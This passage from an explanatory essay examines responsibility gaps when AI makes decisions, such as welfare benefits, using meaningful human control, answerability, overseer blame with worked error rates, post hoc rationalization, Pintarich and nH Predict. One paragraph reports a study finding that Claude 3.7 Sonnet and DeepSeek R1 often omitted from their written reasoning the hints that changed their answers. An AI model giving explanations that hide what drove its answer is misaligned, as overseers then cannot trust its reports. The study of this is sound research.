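Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. Large organisations had trouble finding a culprit long before AI, because many people each contributed a little to a bad outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also describe how much of the discretion in public offices has moved from the case managers who met citizens to the programmers and data analysts who turn the law into software. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of US states where contractors supplied the software for allocating welfare benefits and could not or would not explain its failures. An analyst at the benefits office who decides to treat an unreadable letter as no letter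 makes a rule for every claimant, and a tribunal may never learn that she did.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If engineers made the model fully explainable, the office could tell the claimant why it refused her, but there might still be nobody to blame. If a compensation fund paid her, she would have the money but still no explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that blame always requires explainability. They think a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can deserve blame for the civilians it kills, even if nobody can explain why it attacked them.

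Some people want to preserve blame partly because of its effects. When people always have a good excuse, they have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to be compensated. The anger also remains, and people may direct it at a scapegoat.

### Meaningful human control

Their remedy is meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. It sets two conditions on the whole arrangement of machine, people and organisation, not just the software.

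The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The benefits office asks for doctors' letters to find out how ill people are. If the model treats a badly scanned letter as missing, its decisions no longer respond to that reason, even if it applies its instructions exactly.

The tracing condition requires that, for every relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use knows enough about what the system can and cannot do. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be capable of acting accordingly. The condition fails if an engineer knows about the unreadable letters but thinks refusals are none of her concern, while the director would care about the refusals but does not know about the letters.

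Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the approach to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode, with a human operator on board, killed a pedestrian. The legal process focused on the operator, because she could have intervened and did not. They argue this is too simple. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the state had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. Both seem to share some of the blame, and both owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

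Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that a self-driving car could be under meaningful human control without any supervision if it drove in its own lane, with signs it could read and predictable traffic. If they are right, the benefits office could close its responsibility gaps without putting an officer back in charge of every claim.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that many autonomous systems may not be compatible with meaningful human control, including the kind Matthias had in mind, learning systems that can reprogram themselves in ways that no longer follow anyone's reasons. The remedy for such a system amounts to not using it, but Matthias thought society would refuse to do without these machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also leave open how much knowledge is enough. The director of the benefits office will never know the model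 as well as its engineers do, so someone has to say what she must learn before we can fairly blame her.

### Blaming the choice to delegate

A common reply to Matthias is that we should look for responsibility in an earlier choice. The driver with epilepsy had no control during his seizure, but he knew the risk when he got into the car. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) describes the same reasoning about drunk drivers, whom we blame for a crash because they chose to drink. Someone likewise chose to let the model decide claims, and if we can always trace a harm back to such a choice, there are no responsibility gaps.

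But the drunk driver did something wrong when he drank before driving, whereas the director may have done nothing wrong. Suppose her officers used to refuse 300 eligible people a year and she replaced them with a tested model that refuses 200. We can trace the refusal of the claimant to the director's choice, but the choice was a good one. The reply shows that someone made a decision and can be asked to defend it, but not that anyone deserves blame.

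Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think it can be acceptable for nobody to be responsible. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. They would accept the same for AI, provided that it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible.

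This is the most persuasive way to play down the gap, but it depends on knowing what precautions are reasonable. Engineers have long experience of bridges, but people still disagree about what a developer or a benefits office should check before a model goes into use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that engineers would end up deciding how many failures are acceptable. Engineers might sincerely conclude that they had done everything anyone could expect, and the public might disagree. Courts have met this problem in medicine and have become less willing to let doctors' opinions alone settle whether a doctor was negligent.

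Even a faulty choice may not deserve enough blame to match the harm. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute to people and how much we have a strong intuition that they should bear. Suppose an analyst skipped an afternoon of testing and, as a result, the model refused hundreds of people. The analyst deserves some blame, but many people would feel that hundreds of lost incomes call for more. The mismatch is real, but machines did not create it. If two drivers are equally careless and only one kills a child, it is just as hard to say how much more blame that driver deserves.

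### Too many people who must answer

Kiener asks who must answer for a harm instead of who is to blame for it. On his view, a person must answer for a harm she caused if she had a duty to guard against it. He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't require fault. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck, for example, must still answer for the death.

Kiener borrows the reasoning behind this from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but cannot, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, and he met it but hit one anyway. Kiener thinks the next best thing is for the driver to give the parents an answer, even if only that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. This is separate from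 any compensation he might have to pay under strict liability. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver, not as a proof. A critic could say that he stretches Gardner's point, since the driver did what his obligation required and only the outcome was bad.

Kiener concludes from his analysis of shared causes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and both had an obligation to guard against crashes, so Kiener holds each of them answerable for the whole crash, not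 half of it. The size of a contribution may affect the strength of the duty to answer, or whom we should ask first, but it does not remove the duty. The testers, regulators, designers and safety consultants who contributed must answer as well.

At the benefits office, a clerk scanned the specialist's letter badly, the developer had built a model that ignored it, and the director had set a cut-off that made no allowance for doubt. All three must answer to the claimant. Kiener sees a dilemma, because we cannot in practice question everyone, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The office could answer as an organisation instead, if organisations can answer for what they do.

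Critics may object that machine decisions leave us with no one to blame, and that Kiener has supplied something other than blame. He replies that once we have a fair system for making people answer, the critics must show why we would still need blame. He does not rule blame out, since the answers may reveal that someone was careless.

This reply satisfies some of the claimant's wishes better than others. Kiener distinguishes answering from explaining in detail, so the clerk, the developer and the director could each truthfully tell her that they did their best, and she would still not know why the letter counted for nothing. Even with the many answerable people Kiener describes, there can be a gap in public accountability.

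### Volunteering to be responsible

One person could resolve Kiener's dilemma by choosing to take responsibility. The philosopher David Enoch argues that the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can, and should, make himself responsible by an act of will. Kiener has made a similar proposal about autonomous weapons. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous robots do. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but they think he overlooked the possibility that someone could accept that responsibility voluntarily.

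The strongest objection, in Kiener's own view, is that nobody can become responsible for something simply by saying so. If a woman offers to serve her brother's prison sentence for robbery, he is still the one who committed it. A general who accepts the blame for a robot's killings may be honourable, but accepting it does not make him guilty of them.

Kiener thinks strict moral answerability removes much of this difficulty. If many people already owe an answer, the volunteer gives the others permission to direct their questions to her rather than creating a new responsibility, so singling her out is no longer arbitrary or unjust. This defends volunteering to answer but not volunteering for blame or punishment, and Sparrow holds that a responsible person must be a fitting target for both.

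It also matters how freely a director offers to take responsibility for the model. If the benefits office makes this a condition of her appointment, Sparrow's complaint about unfairness applies again. If the offer is truly optional, a cautious lawyer will advise her not to make it.

### Gaps worth having

John Danaher questions whether we should always want to close the responsibility gap. Munch and colleagues summarise this line of argument as saying that some choices are tragic, and a machine can spare people the psychological burden of making them. For instance, a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may be haunted by either choice.

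Munch and colleagues argue that responsibility gaps can have value even when a choice is not tragic and nobody feels burdened. In their example, which is close to the benefits office, a government must decide whether people or an AI system will process applications for financial aid. Both would make the same number of mistakes of the same kinds. With people in charge, someone will eventually be responsible for denying an applicant the money she is owed, which is bad for the person who wronged her as well as for the applicant.

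Wrongdoing can be bad for the wrongdoer because she may lose her job or suffer from guilt. Munch and colleagues also think that her life goes worse even if what she did has no consequences. They ask the reader to imagine parents whose daughter, Anna, ends up in hospital after a fight with Dora. One of the two attacked and the other defended herself, but the camera footage is useless and neither remembers anything, so nobody will ever find out who started it. Anna's parents would still hope that it was not her. If wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer in this way, the government has a reason to prefer a machine that makes the same mistakes without turning anyone into a wrongdoer. Munch and colleagues claim only that this is one reason among others. They accept that it could still be right to avoid responsibility gaps in most real cases, and they assume for the sake of argument that such gaps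 exist.

Their reason seems weak when the decision is about benefits. An officer who reads a file carefully and makes an honest mistake has little to be ashamed of, so using a machine mainly spares careless and malicious officers. The office could also spare them by training them better or giving them other work. Meanwhile, the applicant loses a person she could blame or question.

Assuming equal accuracy also overlooks a possible harm. If Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are right that people take less care when they can escape blame, a government that welcomes the responsibility gap may end up with a worse machine than one that fears it. Something similar applies to tragic choices, because a doctor who cannot bear to choose between two patients may also be the one who calls every other hospital for a second ventilator.

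## Can someone be blamed for overseeing a system that is more accurate than they are?

If nobody seems to deserve blame when a model decides alone, an office can appoint an overseer, so that the claimant can question a person who had some control over the decision. But the office probably bought the model because it makes fewer mistakes than its officers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that the people supervising the system are then the ones whose imperfections it should make up for. We have to decide what we can fairly blame the overseer for, given that she must judge when to trust herself over a model that is usually right.

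### How often the officer is right

Suppose every claim has a correct answer, yes or no. The model is right about 92% of claims and the officer, working alone, is right about 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is just as likely to be wrong about a claim when the model is right as when it is wrong. Over a year's 10,000 claims, the results look like this.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
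|---|---|---|
| Model right | 7,820 | 1,380 |
| Model wrong | 680 | 120 |

The officer and the model disagree on 2,060 claims. Since the answer is yes or no, one of them is right each time, the model on 1,380 claims and the officer on 680. Counting both wrongful payments and wrongful refusals, the office makes 800 errors if she always defers to the model and 1,500 if she always follows her own view.

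If she knew which disagreements she was right about, only 120 errors would remain. But she believed her own answer in all 2,060 disagreements, including the 1,380 where she was wrong, so she cannot use that belief to decide when to override the system.

When they disagree, the odds are about 2 to 1 against her. To override the model rationally, she needs to notice something specific to the claim that turns up more than about twice as often when she is right as when the model is. Her long experience does not count, because it already contributed to her 85%.

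For example, suppose a recent letter contradicts an older one in 60% of the disagreements where she is right (408 claims) and 20% of those where the model is right (276 claims). If she overrides the model whenever she sees such a contradiction, the office's errors fall from 800 to 668, but she is wrong in 276 of her 684 overrides, or about two in five. A bad result is therefore weak evidence that an override was a mistake when she made it.

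### When the odds change

The officer can do much better if she knows where the model is weak. Suppose 1,000 of the claims include a badly scanned letter, and the model is right about only 600 of them. The officer can read the original letters, so she is still right 85% of the time. She and the model disagree on 430 of these claims, and she is right in 340. She should follow her own view whenever the scan is bad, which alone brings the total down to 550 errors. On the other 9,000 claims, the odds against her when they disagree rise to nearly 4 to 1, so she has even more reason to accept the model's decision there.

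The officer is less useful if she and the model tend to make the same mistakes. The model may have learned mistakes from officers' past decisions, and some files would confuse anyone. Suppose both are wrong about the same 500 claims instead of 120. They now disagree on only 1,300, and the model is right in 1,000 of those, so to justify overruling it she needs a reason that favours her by more than 3 to 1. Their agreement is also less reassuring, because almost 6% of the decisions they agree on are wrong, compared with 1.5% if their errors were independent. Even if they never made the same mistake, the model would still be right in 1,500 disagreements and she in 800, so the odds cannot move far in her favour.

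The way the office organises her work can cause such a correlation. Sterz and colleagues describe how a system's output can act as an anchor, so that people who see it first notice mainly the evidence that fits it. They mention the option of showing the overseer the output only after she has made up her mind.

Using the 2-to-1 figure also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If a wrongful refusal is three times as harmful as a wrongful payment, the officer would do less harm by granting the claim in every disagreement, even without a special reason. But if the office believes this, the director should change the model's cut-off for everyone, so that the outcome does not depend on which claims an officer happens to doubt.

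### Deferring, overriding and asking someone else

Philosophers have long debated how far a layperson should defer to an expert, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies this debate to AI. On the strictest view, preemptionism, an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, not just add to them. Its supporters argue that if the authority has a better track record than you, mixing in your own reasons will only pull you towards your own mistakes.

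Lange thinks this is a bad rule for AI systems. A system may not have considered everything the user knows, and people may assume that it has because its record is so good. It also shows no hesitation that would warn them of a mistake, and it often gives no reasons to take the place of the ones they gave up. Lange would have the officer treat the model's output as a strong reason to weigh with her own. She should defer by default, but not if:

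- the claim is of a kind for which nobody has validated the model;
- there is evidence that the model is biased or keeps making the same error;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it;
- she has evidence that the model plausibly did not consider.

A badly scanned letter could meet the second or the last of these conditions. Lange does not say how strong the officer's evidence has to be, but this can be worked out from the odds. If the letter only slightly favours the claimant, the officer should still defer. When none of the conditions applies, she decides as a preemptionist would, but unlike a preemptionist she has to keep reading the files to notice when one does. Reading them also keeps up her skills. If she stopped reading carefully and her accuracy fell to 75%, the odds against her in a disagreement would rise to nearly 4 to 1.

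Lange expects few current AI systems to warrant this kind of deference, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice when something is wrong. If the 92% figure comes only from the developer's sales material, the officer has much less reason to defer, and a weaker excuse if she does.

Doctors have a similar problem when a diagnostic system contradicts them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) criticises three common answers. Some ethicists say the doctor should defer to the system. Many guidelines and laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require that a person be able to override it. Kempt and Nagel propose that a second doctor look at the case whenever the system and the first doctor disagree.

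Pozzi and colleagues test these answers on an invented case. A 75-year-old patient with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would give no drugs and watch the patient closely. The system has compared the patient with many similar ones, but only the doctor has heard how much the patient fears another bleed. The doctor would ignore that fear by deferring to the system and lose the benefit of the comparison by overriding it. She could instead choose a short course of treatment, a compromise between the two recommendations.

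Overriding a system can also cause harm. Pozzi and colleagues mention a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where a person overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They criticise the guidelines for telling people to override "when necessary" without explaining when that is.

The benefits office cannot partly decide a claim, but the officer can delay the decision while she asks for a better copy of the letter or rings the specialist. Pozzi and colleagues point out that doctors can likewise collect more evidence or repeat a test when a system disagrees with them. Such checks would mean about forty extra enquiries a week at the office, and some applicants would wait longer for their money.

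She can also ask a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues object that a second doctor costs time in an emergency and may recommend yet another treatment. These objections are weaker at the benefits office, because most claims can wait a day and there are only two possible answers. If a second officer, also right 85% of the time and with independent errors, read the 2,060 disputed claims and the office followed the majority, the office would make 429 errors. The real gain would probably be smaller, because officers who trained in the same office are likely to misread the same letters.

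| What the officer does | Errors in 10,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Always follows her own view | 1,500 |
| Always defers | 800 |
| Overrides only when letters contradict each other | 668 |
| Overrides only when the scan is bad | 550 |
| Asks a second officer about every disagreement | 429 |

None of these rules would catch the 120 claims that she and the model both get wrong. Pozzi and colleagues call this problem "false confirmation". A doctor who sees that the system agrees with her may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis, and a rule that requires a second opinion only when they disagree will not help her.

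### The officer's dilemma

Suppose the officer reads the claimant's file and thinks she qualifies, but the model's answer is to refuse. The scan is clear, the model seems to have missed nothing in the file, and no colleague is free.

If the officer defers to the model and it is wrong, she did what the evidence supported. The claimant may find this hard to accept, since the officer read the file, concluded that the claimant qualified, and refused the claim anyway. If the officer overrides the model and is wrong, she went against the evidence, and her only defence is that she felt sure.

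It is therefore much easier to blame her for overriding than for deferring, which gives her a reason to defer if she wants to keep her job. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may leave an output alone if they think they could not explain changing it. Some medical ethicists also put the burden of proof only on the doctor who overrides the system. Bjerring and Busch accept that a doctor's tacit knowledge may sometimes prevail over a superior system, but they ask how this might excuse her for not following it. Pozzi and colleagues criticise them for placing the burden on one side.

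An officer under this pressure may defer to the system every time. The office then makes the same 800 errors it would make without her, but she has signed each one. The office could reduce the pressure by asking for her reasons whether she accepts the system's decision or overrides it. She would then have to explain, for example, why she accepted a refusal based on an unreadable scan.

### What she believed

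Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), gives a formal version of one part of the epistemic condition for blame, which is what the person believed at the time. He wrote it for AI systems, but many of his examples are about human assassins, and it works for officers too. On his definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if her action caused it and, by her own beliefs, some other action would have made it less likely. If she did *a* and the outcome was *o*, there must have been an alternative *b* such that

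P(*o* if she does *a*) > P(*o* if she does *b*).

Suppose the outcome is a wrong decision on the claim. If the officer believes the figures above and has no special reason to doubt the model, she thinks the probability of a wrong decision is 0.33 if she defers and 0.67 if she overrides. If she defers and the model is wrong, she is not responsible, because overriding was more likely to produce an error. She is responsible if she overrides and is wrong. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which starts from the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.34. So his definition leads to the same imbalance between deferring and overriding.

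The answer changes if we describe the outcome as the refusal of a woman who qualifies. The officer could have made this impossible by granting the claim, but by refusing it she gave the outcome a probability of 0.33. She is then responsible even though she deferred. Beckers treats responsibility as necessary for blame but not sufficient. Blame also depends on how bad the outcome was, what it prevented and what the person would have had to give up to act differently. The officer can therefore be responsible for the refusal without deserving blame for it, because granting the claim would more probably have been a mistake.

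Beckers's definition also rules out the excuse that someone else would have done the same. Suppose the officer is certain that the claimant qualifies, but signs the refusal because she knows a colleague will sign it if she does not. Her signature therefore does not make the claimant more likely to lose the money. For such cases, Beckers adds a second clause, under which a person choosing between two actions that make the outcome equally likely is responsible if she chose the one more likely to make her its cause. Otherwise, he argues, each member of a firing squad could escape responsibility by pointing to the others.

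But Beckers takes a person's beliefs as they are. An officer who wrongly thinks she is more accurate than the model believes that every override makes an error less likely, so on Beckers's account she would not be responsible for any of the errors she added. We also need to ask whether she should have known better.

### What she should have known

*Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra's thesis on how doctors can use systems whose reasoning they cannot inspect, examines when ignorance is a person's own fault. A doctor is not to blame for failing to cure a patient if nobody has discovered a treatment, but he probably is if he failed because he did not pay attention when his teachers covered the treatment at medical school. Philosophers call his earlier inattention a "benighting act" because it left him in the dark. On the usual view, he is to blame for the harm he did in ignorance only if he is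 to blame for the benighting act.

An overseer could commit such an act by skipping the training session on the model's known weaknesses, or by never asking how often the model is wrong about claims like the one in front of her. Like the driver with epilepsy, she might also accept the post knowing that she will have forty seconds per claim and no access to the letters.

Blaming her for the earlier act raises the same question, because she may not have known it was wrong. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, think we must keep going back until we find a moment when she knowingly did wrong. Such moments are rare, so on this view we could seldom blame anyone. William FitzPatrick thinks we can blame her if her ignorance came from a vice such as laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity, even if she did not realise she had it.

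Mishra is drawn to the more practical test of whether she could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If the office told her that the model performs poorly on bad scans and what to do about them, she has no excuse for forgetting. Courts apply a similar test in negligence cases, where they compare a doctor with a professional who uses reasonable skill and care.

Mishra adds that a person deserves less blame if the knowledge was hard to get. To use a diagnostic model well, a doctor needs to know how accurate it is for this kind of patient, how accurate he is himself, and how much weight to give the model's answer when it differs from his. Medical training does not teach doctors to work this out. Similarly, the benefits officer cannot calculate her own accuracy of 85%. The office could do so by testing her and the model on closed claims, and could also try out different rules for handling disagreements,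 as Mishra suggests for doctors. If it has done neither, it cannot fairly blame her for misjudging the odds, although it could blame her for never asking about them.

In one of Mishra's harder cases, a doctor uses a model that is as reliable as he is. When they disagree, he sticks to his own diagnosis without much thought, and the patient suffers as a result. He seems careless, but some philosophers who study disagreement defend sticking to your own view in such cases, partly because trusting yourself seems intuitively right. Mishra leaves open whether the doctor is to blame. The officer has a weaker defence if she knows that the model is more accurate than she is, since this argument is about equally reliable judges.

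Her earlier failure also limits how many errors we can blame her for. Suppose she always defers because she skipped the session on bad scans. With the training, she could have reduced the errors from 800 to 550, so her failure caused 250 errors. The other 550 would have happened anyway.

Her blame also depends on whether she could have refused the post. Beckers's second clause means she cannot excuse herself by saying someone else would have taken it. But if she would have lost her job by refusing, she deserves less blame.

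### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer has causal power if she can change the system's decisions or their effects, and epistemic access if she knows enough about the situation to see a risk and what would reduce it. She has self-control if she can decide on an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions if she wants to do the job properly. They argue that the first three conditions are enough to make her morally responsible, and that she is effective if she also meets the fourth.

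Each condition can fail at the benefits office. The officer lacks causal power if her button changes nothing, which Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. She lacks epistemic access if she has only forty seconds per claim. After hundreds of correct decisions, boredom will make an ordinary person's attention drift, and Sterz and colleagues count this as a loss of self-control, not as laziness. Her intentions may also suffer if the office asks her to look for mistakes but rewards her for clearing claims quickly.

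None of the conditions requires the officer to be more accurate than the model. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer needs enough knowledge to achieve her aims, not perfect knowledge. An officer who defers to the model on most claims and steps in when the scan is bad reduces the number of errors, although she would do worse than the model if she decided every claim herself. She meets the conditions for the errors she can recognise, but not for those that look just like correct decisions.

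Neither Santoni de Sio and Mecacci nor Sterz and colleagues specify how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open deliberately because it depends on the setting.

### Choice and the feeling of responsibility

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how people feel when a system narrows their choices. They analysed answers from 274 people recruited online to watch over a delivery drone. Each person saw ten 40-second flight videos. In every video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the person had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For some people, a simulated AI had greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. The AI never removed the right action in the first nine videos, but in the last one every action led to a crash.

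People with one available action chose faster and were correct more often than the others. They also felt less responsible, felt less of a causal link to the crash, and thought they had known less. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no difference to how accurate they were or how responsible they felt. The option to reject everything accounted for fewer than one in fifty decisions.

The restriction therefore improved decisions only when it left people no choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases, since the person adds little and does not feel responsible. More hopefully, they suggest that designers might be able to remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, if they leave a real choice.

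The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. No available action could have prevented the last crash, yet people who had several to choose from felt more responsible than those who had only one. Their feelings seem to have depended on having a choice rather than on being able to change the outcome. An office could exploit this by giving its officers a second button that makes no difference, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Conversely, an officer who can only click "approve" may feel innocent even though she skipped the training and never told anyone that the letters were unreadable.

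The participants were probably not experts, no real drone crashed, and the AI made no mistakes until the last video. An officer who has seen the model make mistakes might feel differently about approving its decisions.

### What the officer can still answer for

The officer does not deserve blame for a wrong decision merely because she accepted it from a more accurate model. If nothing in the file suggested an error, she had no way to tell this claim from the many where the model was right and she was wrong. If the office punishes her anyway, she becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

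She can deserve blame for how she did her part of the work. A tribunal could fairly ask whether she read the claimant's file, whether she noticed the bad scan and acted on it, and whether she looked for more evidence or a second opinion when the office gave her time to. If she overrode the model, the tribunal could ask what she saw in the file that favoured her answer. It could also ask about her conduct before the claim arrived, such as whether she took the training and told the director that the model kept missing scanned letters.

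For these questions to be fair, the office must give her the time, the letters and the error rates. If it gave her none of them, the tribunal should question the director instead.

The claimant may still want an answer from the officer, even if the officer did nothing wrong, and on Kiener's view of answerability she may be entitled to one. Suppose she asks why the officer refused her claim after judging her eligible. The officer can truthfully say that the model is right in about two out of three such disagreements, and that nothing she found in the file was something the model had failed to account for. That defends the officer's decision to defer, but it does not tell the claimant what led the model to reject her claim.

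## Does a human who signs off on an AI decision give its real reasons?

An officer who accepts a more accurate model's recommendation to refuse a claim can honestly say that she deferred to the model, but she may give a different reason in the refusal letter. Suppose she writes that the medical evidence does not show a lasting loss of function. She adds this explanation after agreeing with the model, because the form has a box for reasons.

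Her sentence may be a post hoc rationalization, a reason that someone comes up with after a decision and that did not lead to it. She need not be lying, and the sentence may even be true. We can test whether it explains the refusal by asking what she would have done if the model had recommended paying the same claim. If she would have approved it and written that the specialist's letter does show a lasting loss of function, then the recommendation determined her decision, and she used the file only to word her reason.

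### Explaining a choice nobody made

People can give reasons for a choice they didn't make without noticing. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

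Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches, including those they mentioned only afterwards. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made. One participant said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. These explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness.

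The effect extends beyond faces to moral opinions. In a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 160 people filled in a survey about moral questions, and a trick page then reversed two of their answers. When they reviewed the survey, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

Unlike the participants in the experiments, a benefits officer has a legal test to apply and a file to check it against, and nobody has misled her about who made the recommendation. So although the experiments show that people can sincerely construct reasons for an outcome they were given, they don't show how often officers do this.

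In *Who Goes First?* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Some recorded their own provisional findings before they saw the AI's, and the others saw the AI's findings straight away. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. The X-rays were the same, so the order changed what some radiologists concluded. If one of those radiologists saw the AI's finding first and justified her conclusion only by what the X-ray showed, she would have left out part of the cause. The sample was small, but the radiologists were doing their ordinary work.

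Language models can also write the reasons. Suppose the benefits office buys one that takes the file and the first model's score and drafts a paragraph supporting the refusal. The officer corrects a date and signs. The claimant then has a fluent explanation, signed by an officer who did not write it, for a result that came from a different model.

Signing such a draft may also change what the officer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts moved towards that side, as did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. An officer who edits a hundred drafted refusals a week might come to believe the reasons in them, and would then pass a test of sincerity.

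Having one model both decide the claim and explain it would not be enough. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of what led to its answer.

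### A letter with no decision behind it

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an Australian court had to decide whether something counts as a decision if no one was thinking when it was issued. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) describes the case.

Mr Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer typed details into a template, and a computer generated a letter in which the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January. The officer did not read it before it went out. Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid that amount on time. The office later told him the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it decided to waive only part of the interest.

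Pintarich argued that the office had already decided the matter in the letter and could not decide it again. The Full Federal Court ruled against him in 2018 by two judges to one. The majority accepted that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

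Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought complex decisions without any human mental process were "rapidly becoming unexceptional" and doubted the traditional test suited them. He also objected that officials could avoid being bound by a letter sent in their own name by pointing to what they had or had not been thinking. The majority thought such cases were unlikely to arise often. Huggins doubts this, citing a 2017 count of 29 legal provisions that already let computers decide on behalf of Australian officials.

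In this case, the rule that decisions need a human mind protected the tax office, whose officer had not checked the letter, and left Pintarich to bear the cost of careless automation. The rule would also do little about empty signatures, because an officer who glances at a recommendation and agrees has probably reached a conclusion, and the majority's test does not depend on how she reached it.

### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

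A dispute is under way in the United States over decisions that did pass through human reviewers. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported one such decision in 2023, in a series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Frances Walter, aged 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. A tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients, estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day.

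Her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a medical director at NaviHealth, which made the tool, cited the 16.6 days and asserted that she had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, after she had spent her life savings, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars.

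KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a similar patient, Ken Drost, whose plan wanted to stop paying after the 16 days naviHealth had predicted. A match between the plan's decision and the prediction is weak evidence by itself, because a careful doctor would often agree with a good estimate. It is stronger evidence in Walter's case because the notes were evidence against the estimate.

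UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, the company set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Former case managers said they risked dismissal if they missed the target. Case managers only made recommendations, and a physician made the final decision. But in 2021 staff complained that one physician kept overruling their advice to continue care, and a supervisor replied that this physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A NaviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

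Other patients and their families brought a class action against UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Walter had a different insurer, so her case is not part of it. UnitedHealth's insurance contracts promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, but the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict made them instead. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and he did not rule on whether they were.

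UnitedHealth denies the allegations. In *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), its insurance arm told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that the tool helps staff and families plan care. The company's lawyers point out in their *Letter from Defendants* (2025) that the contract's promise follows a Medicare regulation requiring a physician or other suitable professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. So neither side disputes that a human had to review the denials, but they disagree about whether the review determined anything.

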